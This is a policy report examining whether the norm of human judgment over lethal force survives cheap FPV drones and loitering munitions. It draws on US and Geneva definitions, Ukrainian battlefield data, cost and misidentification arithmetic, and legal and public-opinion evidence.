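# Whether human control of lethal force survives the spread of cheap drones

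## What counts as human control of a drone strike

Human control of lethal force is the principle that a person, not a machine, should judge whether to kill. Many governments endorse some version of it. For more than a decade, states have argued over what it requires of autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Cheap drones have made that argument more pressing. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, inexpensive aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its onboard camera, often straight into the target. A loitering munition is a single-use weapon that circles over an area before attacking. Both increasingly carry software that can finish an attack without the pilot, and some of that software can also pick the target.

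In this report, the human-control norm is the shared expectation that a person exercises judgment over each use of lethal force. Observers can't easily tell whether the norm survives, because an army can fly the same drone with or without a person choosing the target, and the wreckage looks the same in both cases.

### One strike, step by step

A strike has seven steps. A person or machine searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, chooses it as the target, approves the attack, steers the weapon in, and keeps or loses the chance to abort. A person can carry out any of these steps.

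People object least to handing over searching and detecting, because detection alone kills no one. Steering also matters less than it might seem. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, takes over only after the pilot has chosen the target. Identification is more of a problem, because a person who approves an attack on something the software has labelled a tank is relying on that label unless the picture is good enough to check it. Choosing the target and approving the attack matter most morally. Aborting depends on the radio link, so it is the first of these functions a crew loses to jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or blocks satellite navigation.

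The level of delegation is a five-point scale of how much of this sequence people have handed to the drone.

| Level | What the person does | What the drone does | US category | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilots the drone to impact | At most, highlights objects on the screen | Outside the US policy, as a manually guided munition | In the loop |
| 2 | Picks the target | Finishes the attack | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
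| 3 | Approves the target | Searches, proposes a target, attacks after approval | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| 4 | Watches and can stop the attack | Selects and attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
| 5 | Sets limits before launch, then has no live role | Selects and attacks | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

The US categories come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. That covers levels 4 and 5, because a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by an operator, which covers levels 2 and 3. The loop terms are older shorthand, and the Congressional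 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the US categories in the same way.

The semi-autonomous category is very wide. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. At level 3, the operator may make that decision just by pressing a button beside a picture. A level 2 pilot who has hunted down a particular vehicle has done much more, but both weapons count as semi-autonomous.

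*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out that the 2023 revision of the directive replaced "human operator" with "operator". This change matters less than it appears to, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

### The same drone at every level

A drone with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises military vehicles can be used at different levels of human control. At level 1, the crew leaves the software off or uses it only to draw boxes round vehicles on the screen, and the pilot flies the drone into a vehicle. At level 2, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and releases the controls, and the drone follows that vehicle and hits it even if jamming has cut the link. At level 3, the drone searches by itself, sends back a picture of a possible target and waits for a crew member to approve the strike.

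Changing one setting moves a drone to level 4, where it reports its target and attacks unless the supervisor stops it in time. For level 5, the commander only has to order a launch into an area where nobody expects the link to hold, with the drone set to attack any vehicle that matches. The airframe, camera and recognition software stay the same. A level 4 drone that loses its link in flight becomes a level 5 drone unless someone has set it to break off.

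Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a real example, the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop" (level 4), but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each target (level 3). Outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's word. The same problem affects the dispute over whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya.

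If settings and orders determine a drone's level, a definition can be based on either what the weapon can do or what its owner intends to do with it. The US directive uses both. It defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do and semi-autonomous ones by what someone intends, so a drone with a working level 5 mode and strict level 2 orders fits both definitions. The directive uses intention to decide which weapons need special approval from senior officials.

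In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report that includes a working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. Before the group adopted the description, its chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern all of it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

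So a drone that can select its own targets, flown by a crew with orders to approve every one, may count as semi-autonomous under Washington's definition and as a lethal autonomous weapon under Geneva's. The capability test has a practical advantage because an inspector can in principle examine software, whereas intentions leave no trace in it. But the test also covers weapons whose owners use them with great restraint. It is less clear how it treats a drone whose autonomous mode is disabled by a software lock that its owner can remove. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a similar problem for definitions based on purpose. In their example, overseers send armed drones out only to look, then switch them to strike mode once they find enemy positions. Under a purpose-based definition, the drones become autonomous weapons mid-flight.

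### When the target group scatters

Under the US definition, a weapon remains semi-autonomous while it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, even if the operator did not pick out each vehicle. Just Security describes a case that is hard to settle under this rule. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

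The directive's glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes general classes and particular models of tank. The text states the exclusion of broad classes outright, although Just Security treats it as something a reader might infer from the examples. The chair in Geneva made the same distinction in September. Under that distinction, a group is specific if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves, and a system that selects which members of a category to attack fits the description of LAWS.

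Neither text settles how long a person's choice of a vehicle still counts after the vehicle moves. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so before the swarm takes off, each tank could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The same area could hold other tanks, captured tanks and vehicles that only resemble tanks from above. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each vehicle continuously, the strike is still aimed at the vehicles the commander chose and remains at level 2. If the swarm has lost them and finds tanks again by their appearance, the strike is at level 5, however the orders describe it, because the swarm is matching a type and nobody chose the particular tank it hits.

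The directive counts some older "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous because the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on a prediction of where things will be, which becomes less reliable the longer the munition flies. Limiting the time between a person's choice of target and the strike would solve much of this problem, but a sensible limit for ships would be far too long for men on motorcycles.

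### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The US requires that all these weapons leave their commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. It quotes a 2018 US paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" with no fixed level for every context. A commander could meet the standard by studying an area, satisfying himself that only enemy armour is in it, and launching a level 5 drone for half an hour.

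Many supporters of a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. The British campaign group Article 36 wrote in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states must not permit any weapon or practice without such control. The following year's Geneva draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), accepted either phrase, provided the text banned systems that inherently lack such control.

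The disagreement about timing matters more than the vocabulary. For the United States, it can be enough for a person to judge the area and the kind of target before launch. Turkey took a similar position in Geneva in September, when its delegate said on the record that "human judgment" in the agreed text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The human-control norm is stricter and requires a judgment about the particular use of force against the particular target. Levels 1 to 3 meet it, provided the person at level 3 has the time and information needed to refuse. Level 4 meets it only if the supervisor could realistically have stepped in, and one supervisor watching dozens of drones probably could not. Level 5 does not meet it when the drone chooses among targets that nobody has looked at.

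### Harpy and the older exceptions

By that measure armies were breaking the norm long before anyone strapped a warhead to a quadcopter. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security judges that it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood add anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines to the list of old weapons that fit. (The US directive leaves mines out of its scope; Article 36 considers them autonomous weapons all the same.)

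These weapons, landmines aside, caused less alarm than drones do now, largely because of their targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become targets only through their use or location. Unlike a military radar, a civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may no longer be a target by the afternoon. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender no longer is one. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk serious violations. It asked the experts to add a ban on such weapons and to restore a rule from earlier drafts limiting other autonomous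 weapons to objects that are military by nature. The draft before the experts in August 2026 contained neither provision.

Harpy therefore suggests that the norm always had an exception for a narrow class of military equipment, even though a strike on a radar can kill its crew. It is weak evidence that the norm had already been abandoned. The scale and price of the newer weapons, and the use of such software against people, now need explaining.

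### What survival and erosion would look like

A norm is a shared expectation about how one ought to behave. If armies keep pilots in charge because recognition software is poor, that is a habit rather than a norm, and it will end when the software improves. A norm becomes apparent when armies would benefit from breaking it. Some still comply, while those that break it tend to deny doing so or make excuses, and others criticise them.

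Human control could erode separately in stated policy, law, weapon design and battlefield conduct. A government can rewrite its policy quickly; in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Law changes more slowly. The general rules of war already bind drone crews, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the CCW's review conference failed to open negotiations on one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status; Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition. Weapon design is separate from use, since a drone may have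 a level 5 mode that its owner never switches on. Battlefield conduct, the level at which crews actually run their drones, matters most to the people underneath.

The norm survives if armed forces that could usefully run drones at levels 4 and 5 against people mostly stay at levels 1 to 3, and hide, excuse or punish departures. Forces without working software provide no evidence either way. The norm erodes if attacks on people at levels 4 and 5 become routine and commanders no longer feel they need to justify them. It could also erode partially, if the old exception for radars is extended to tanks and then lorries while crews still pick out people on foot by eye.

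Human control would survive only in words if governments kept affirming human judgment while their crews moved up the scale. A standard as flexible as "appropriate levels" makes this easy, because the wording can stay unchanged while practice goes from level 2 to level 5. A narrow definition of autonomy has the same effect. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was written to make that declaration possible. The ministry has since broadened the definition, though it is still narrower than the American one.

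## Why jamming, scarce operators and low cost favour autonomy

Armies began putting guidance software on cheap drones mainly because piloted ones usually miss. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that, according to Ukrainian operators, small, low-cost FPV drones succeed on about 10 to 15% of missions. Even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Broken radio links and pilot error each cause many of the failures, and software that flies the last stretch reduces both kinds of failure.

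### Losing the link

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports independent statistics that Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties, Ukraine's own jammers about another 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

Terrain also cuts the radio link. The crew may be 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, trees, buildings and hills come between it and the antenna. Pilots sometimes respond by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that momentum will carry it there.

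That rarely works against a moving target. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 12 to 18 seconds to cover that distance, while a lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves 100 to 150 metres. Terminal guidance solves the problem if the pilot can lock on to the lorry from outside the jammer's reach. CSIS reports that the software recognises targets in combat at an average range of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that such guidance spread across FPV drones from 2025 and largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay had described.

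The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay by an advocate of more autonomy, argues that human approval of every strike is "effectively dead", partly because the pilot's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. But a pilot who has locked on to a lorry has already chosen the target, so jamming after that point removes only the chance to abort. Losing that chance matters if a civilian walks into view, but much less than losing the choice of target.

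A supplier can also cut the link. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service from the American company SpaceX, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that used it to fail (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

Links are also getting longer, because the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones make movement deadly, has deepened. In October 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief put its depth at up to 10 kilometres (Kizilov, 2025, *"Kill zone" on Ukrainian front line now 10 km wide*). Seven months later the head of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, estimated 25 kilometres or more on each side of the line. Brovdi was measuring how far out strikes come regularly (Levytska, 2026, *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*), and the earlier figure may be based on a different measure. Later estimates are close to Brovdi's. In July 2026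 a corps commander put the depth at 20 to 25 kilometres and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*). In October, Myre (2026) put it at 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*. Crews that pull back to safer ground have to send their signals across more hills and past more jammers.

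### Crews are scarce and exposed

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, flying one FPV drone to one target takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the attack. Ukraine's basic pilot course lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay doubted the quality of its graduates. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

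Both armies hunt these crews. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Meanwhile the number of drones keeps growing. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine budgeted for 9 million in 2026. Brovdi says Russia's drone units also grew, passing 100,000 people that spring (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*).

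Better aim saves labour as well as drones. Jajcay gives 15 minutes as the time for a sortie in ideal conditions. For a crew of four, a 15% hit rate would then mean almost seven person-hours of work per hit, compared with about 1.3 at 75%.

Software can also let one crew run several drones. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, told Defense One (2025) that its product reduces a crew from nine people to three. In Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a Ukrainian officer gave the same numbers and said his unit usually flew three drones at once, so the saving may amount to one crew doing the work of three. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a Ukrainian unit in which a single pilot runs a whole raid.

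Remote piloting is another way to protect operators. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes Ukraine's effort to let people fly interceptor drones from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. This keeps both the pilot and the pilot's judgment, but it makes the drone depend more on its communications link.

### Too little time to approve each shot

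If attacking drones stay within range for T seconds and a defender needs t seconds to judge each one, the defender can approve at most T/t shots. An FPV drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in 18 seconds. A defender who needs five seconds for each judgment can approve three shots in that time, so in an attack by eight drones, five get through unopposed.

The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve each interception during a drone attack can lead to more deaths than it prevents. It cites Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without that approval.

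Attackers have more time because they decide when to begin, and they can often assign targets before launch. Their difficulty is the number of targets. Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out as many as 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, or about one every 50 seconds. Avengers does not fire anything, and people check what it finds. If there are too few people, they may end up approving whatever the software shows them, which would bring a drone that is officially at level 3 close to level 4.

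### What a hit costs

If a drone costs c and hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each hit, so the cost per hit is c/p. A guidance module that costs m and raises the hit rate from p0 to p1 pays for itself when

(c + m)/p1 < c/p0, or equivalently p1/p0 > 1 + m/c.

A $50 module on a $500 drone therefore has to raise the hit rate by only a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%.

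| Case | Cost of drone and module | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, middle of CSIS range | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,330 |
| Guided, middle of CSIS range | $550 | 75% | 1.3 | $730 |
| Piloted, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | 2.3 | $1,160 |
| Guided, with a dearer module | $600 | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |
| Guided, if it never missed | $550 | 100% | 1 | $550 |

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on those figures, so they are based on accounts from users and sellers rather than a published count. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the cautious end of its ranges, while the midpoints imply a fivefold improvement.

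Jajcay's $500 figure covers the materials used in one sortie. That price may now include guidance, since *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone in that price class with terminal guidance. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that makes the guidance module, gives its price as $50 to $100. RBC-Ukraine says this is less than 10% of the price of a typical FPV drone, but a $100 module would be 20% of the price of a $500 drone. The crew savings at Swarmer are also a company's claim, although the Ukrainian officer supports them.

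The case looks weaker on Jajcay's figures. His team hit its target, with a working warhead, on 43% of sorties. (Counting missions the team declined to fly lowers the rate to 20 to 30%, but those missions used up no drones.) A $100 module that raised the rate from 43% to 75% would cut the cost per hit by about a third, compared with more than three-quarters using CSIS's midpoints and a $50 module. Even 75% looks optimistic for that team. If software had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming, and all those drones had hit and exploded, the rate would have been 74%. In practice, about a tenth of the team's sorties reached the target but the warhead failed to detonate, which guidance software can't fix. CSIS's interviewees may also have used a looser standard for a hit, since they expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the aiming point.

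The module would still have paid for itself at any hit rate above 52%, so the economic case holds even if the claimed hit rate is considerably exaggerated. This favours guided drones over piloted ones, but not necessarily drones over other weapons. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and most of the team's sorties were against targets that something else had already struck.

### What levels 4 and 5 would add

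Nearly all of this gain comes at level 2, where a person still picks the target. Going from piloted to guided drones saves about $2,600 per hit at CSIS's midpoints. Even a drone that never missed would save only another $180. Letting the drone choose its own target would probably save less, because duds, flat batteries and bad weather would still cause failures.

The labour savings don't require level 4 or 5 either. The Decoder reports that in Swarmer's missions, a person selects the area and authorises the attack once the software has identified a target. These missions are level 3. Level 2 was enough for a massed attack in a live-fire test described in iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together*, where one operator picked three targets on a screen and software flew three drones into them at the same moment.

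The case for levels 4 and 5 therefore depends on targets that a drone at a lower level could not attack at all. These might include targets that a drone has to search for beyond the reach of its link. A person can choose a fuel depot from a map before launch, but a supply lorry 80 kilometres behind the front has to be found on the day. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes a zone 30 to 120 kilometres behind the front where Russian logistics had been fairly safe, because ordinary FPV drones could not fly that far. Ukraine began hitting convoys there regularly in the spring of 2026, according to Axe. The Hornet, one of the drones used, has jam-resistant communications, and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes Ukrainian targeting software that finds targets for an operator to confirm. The campaign is therefore good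 evidence for longer links and better recognition, but it does not show what drones could achieve without a link. Nor does the success rate above 80% that a Russian Telegram channel credited to the Hornet provide evidence about level 5.

*Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest. But it later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". It gives no hit rate for these systems.

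Interception makes a stronger case for autonomy, because time really is short and the target usually has nobody on board. The norm of human control concerns lethal force, so it applies only weakly to shooting down an uncrewed drone, although falling wreckage and mistaken identity can still put people at risk. Yet the results so far have come largely with people involved. Molloy reports that Ukraine stopped 92% of Shahed-type attack drones in May 2026 by all methods together, and a Ukrainian brigade credits interceptor drones with one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed. Those interceptors cost $1,000 to $5,000 each and depend on radar crews and skilled pilots. One of Molloy's interviewees said that all the manufacturers were working towards full autonomy "but they are not there yet". StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that one interceptor with terminal guidance downs Shaheds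 nearly every time. If that is even roughly right, level 4 could improve little on a single interception, and its advantage would lie in handling many at once.

There is hardly any combat evidence on massed attack. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, explains in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that today's "swarms" are several drones under one operator, and that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Swarmer's software had run up to 25 drones in tests and eight in combat. One person can plausibly approve eight targets if the attack can wait a minute or two. One person could not do the same for 100 drones chasing moving vehicles, and level 4 would start to matter.

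### Does terminal guidance lead to full autonomy?

Some makers of terminal guidance intend it to lead to full autonomy. One of them, The Fourth Law, describes it as the first of five steps, followed by automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Only automatic targeting changes who chooses the target, so an army could adopt the other four steps and stay at level 2.

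Much of the equipment can be reused as drones become more autonomous, since the same drone can run at any level of autonomy. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its target recognition runs on very inexpensive hardware, and another Ukrainian company's module already recognises infantry, civilian cars and tanks. Data can be reused too, because a pilot who marks a vehicle on the screen also produces a labelled example for training the next version.

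Identifying a target is harder for software than following one. Software that follows a vehicle a pilot has marked only has to track a shape for some seconds. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* classes terminal guidance and target locking among the specific, predictable tasks that are easier to put on a drone because they need little computing power. A drone that searches by itself has to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In an invented example, if it passes over 100 vehicles, two of them military, and its software flags 95% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones, it will raise about two correct alarms and five false ones. The same software would seem excellent to a pilot who had already found the right vehicle.

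Inflatable tanks, camouflage, fog and darkness make the errors more frequent. CSIS says in its summary that the software counters decoys that fool the human eye, but in its chapter on target recognition it lists decoys among the most pressing problems for the algorithms.

How much these errors matter to an army depends on what else is in the area. The cost formula treats a strike on a decoy and a strike on a bus alike, as a miss that wastes $550, because it leaves out the passengers. Commanders might therefore accept poor recognition in a place they believed to be empty. The Lieber Institute essay proposes letting certified drones attack freely in map squares that contain no civilians or friendly troops. Even the kill zone does not reliably meet that condition. Levytska mentions four civilians, one of them injured, whom Ukrainian soldiers had recently brought out of it with a ground robot.

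Level 2 thus makes level 5 cheaper to try but removes much of the reason to try it. Better jamming could restore that reason. Terminal guidance works because a pilot can lock on from about a kilometre away, while a portable jammer reaches only 300 metres. If defenders could reliably jam the video link from two kilometres out, the pilot would lose the picture before getting close enough to choose a target. The army would then have to use another kind of link, such as a fibre-optic cable, give up the strike, or let the drone choose the target.

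## What keeps people in the decision

A drone that chooses its own target can be wrong about what the target is, whose it is and whether attacking it is lawful. Such mistakes are probably the biggest obstacle to levels 4 and 5, and their number depends as much on where the drone flies as on how good its software is.

### Few false alarms, many wrong targets

Suppose that a share p of the objects a drone sees are lawful targets. Its software flags a share s of those targets and, by mistake, a share f of everything else. If the drone attacks whatever it flags, the share of its attacks aimed at lawful targets is

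p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The table uses invented figures for software that seems good because it finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on only 1% of other objects.

| Where the drone searches | Lawful targets among objects seen | Right attacks per 100 | Wrong attacks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around an armoured column | 50% | 99 | 1 |
| Contested ground near the front | 10% | 91 | 9 |
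| Supply road behind the front | 2% | 65 | 35 |
| Town | 0.5% | 31 | 69 |

In the town, 10,000 objects include 50 targets. The software flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the other 9,950. To bring wrong attacks down to 5 in every 100 attacks, its makers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,200.

Having a person check each flag still lets many wrong attacks through. If the checker rejects 80% of the false alarms and passes 95% of the real targets, about 43 right attacks and 20 wrong ones go ahead, so nearly a third are still wrong. This assumes the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the software, although both work from the same blurred picture. The same calculation applies to pilots who hunt alone. They do better when a reconnaissance crew has already reported a target, because the report raises p before the drone takes off.

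Even software that recognised every target correctly could make unlawful attacks. It would be correct to label a wounded soldier as a soldier, but attacking him would be unlawful. It would also have to recognise surrender from behaviour that may last only a few seconds. Older weapons have a similar problem. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a radar-seeking missile will hit a radar even if it stands on top of a school or a hospital. Harvard's Belfer Center describes software that looks for civilians and protective symbols and pauses an attack when it finds them. This could spare some ambulances, but it would not help the wounded soldier, and the software can miss a civilian as easily as it can miss a tank.

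Friendly fire is the most direct worry for armies. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an American survey experiment on autonomous weapons, cites several incidents in which the Patriot air defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Most infantrymen don't carry the kind of transponder that identifies aircraft, and in Ukraine both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

Horowitz argues that commanders have strong reason to insist on reliable weapons, since their lives depend on them. That incentive guards well against friendly fire and fairly well against strikes on decoys, which waste drones. It protects civilians on the enemy's side of the line much less. It would also give commanders less reason to keep a person in the decision if the software improved. Horowitz does not find the ethical case against autonomy very persuasive if a machine hits its intended target more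 reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person remains accountable for using it.

### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

Armies can avoid much of this risk by protecting the link instead of replacing the pilot. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies. Video and commands travel along the cable, where jamming can't reach them, so the pilot sees the target until impact and can still turn the drone away.

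Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2023, and Ukraine adopted them after losing many vehicles to them, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). They work in places that radio doesn't reach. Ukrainian troops used to drive safely along forest roads because trees blocked the radio signal, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told RFE/RL. By May 2026, 90% of the drones Russia used for attacks in part of Kharkiv region were fibre-optic, according to a Ukrainian drone operator cited in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). That was one soldier's estimate for one sector, but it suggests how far an army can go to keep pilots in control when the main problem is the link to the drone.

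Range is the main limit on fibre-optic drones. Most Ukrainian units fly them 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The operator in Kharkiv said Russian spools had grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50 in a year. A longer cable needs a heavier reel, and experts cited by Odessa Journal think drones can fly beyond 40 kilometres only if they carry a smaller warhead or are larger and clumsier. Cables also snag and tangle, although the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes weight and tangling as less of a handicap than expected. Supply is also a problem. An officer in a Ukrainian National Guard brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that the state supplied at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones units needed, and that soldiers paid for some of the rest themselves. Demand from data centres has since helped push up the price of cable.

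A crew sitting 10 kilometres behind its own front line with 25 kilometres of cable can reach at most 15 kilometres past it. That covers much of the kill zone but none of the supply roads further back. A drone with a 50-kilometre spool would reach the nearest of those roads but carry a smaller charge. Cable also doesn't save labour, since each drone still needs a pilot, and it gives a defender no extra time to judge incoming drones.

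Near the front, then, cable relieves the pressure to delegate. If it became too expensive there, crews could go back to radio and terminal guidance and still choose their targets. Deeper behind the line, cable only delays the decision about whether to delegate. It may also push the other side towards autonomy. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov described efforts to intercept long-range fibre-optic drones and cut their cables. He expected the search for a response to lead to autonomous drones, which he called "the next phase of the war". If these are mostly interceptors, they would do little to weaken the norm of human control.

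### Trust, blame and legal review

Officers' distrust of machines also slows delegation, at least in the United States. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) used a survey experiment and found that American service members doubted the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. The experiment varied nine features of the technology, including how the military would use it and who would oversee it, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, so a run of successful strikes could presumably build it. The service members' answers might also differ if they were losing crews every week.

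GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes a shared view in Ukraine that a person should be able to stop a strike. No legislation backs this view, so commanders could abandon it without repealing a specific rule. Troops at the front can distrust AI while those above them trust it too much. Horowitz worries less about drone swarms than about senior leaders who rely on AI summaries and recommendations they don't understand.

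Legal liability gives commanders a more personal reason for caution. The laws of war require them to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Horowitz thinks these duties and the Pentagon's rules on the use of force matter more than the autonomy directive in keeping people involved. Some philosophers and lawyers see a "responsibility gap" when a machine makes a choice nobody foresaw, because it seems unfair to punish the commander and pointless to punish the machine. Others reply that a commander who launches a weapon recklessly is already responsible for what it does.

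Both sides have a point, because a commander's liability depends on what the commander knew. Someone who sent a level 5 drone into a town, knowing that most of its alarms there would be false, would have little excuse, but a prosecutor would struggle to convict someone who relied in good faith on a manufacturer's accuracy figures. Liability also deters only if somebody investigates. Schneider asked Horowitz what use the rules were under political leaders who disregard them, and Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon, whatever weapon it used.

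Legal review comes before a weapon reaches the troops. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers can require tests, refuse approval or attach conditions to a weapon's use.

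Cheap drones strain this system. A manufacturer can retrain recognition software within days, and it isn't clear how large an update has to be before lawyers should treat the result as a new weapon. A single accuracy figure also doesn't help them much, because the software in the table would be right 99 times in 100 around an armoured column but wrong more than two-thirds of the time in a town. A serious review would therefore have to specify where troops may use the weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also criticises existing frameworks for not separating weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous ones, and proposes a definition based on how the systems behave.

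### What the public thinks

Public support for human control is firmer in principle than in particular cases. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In every country they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

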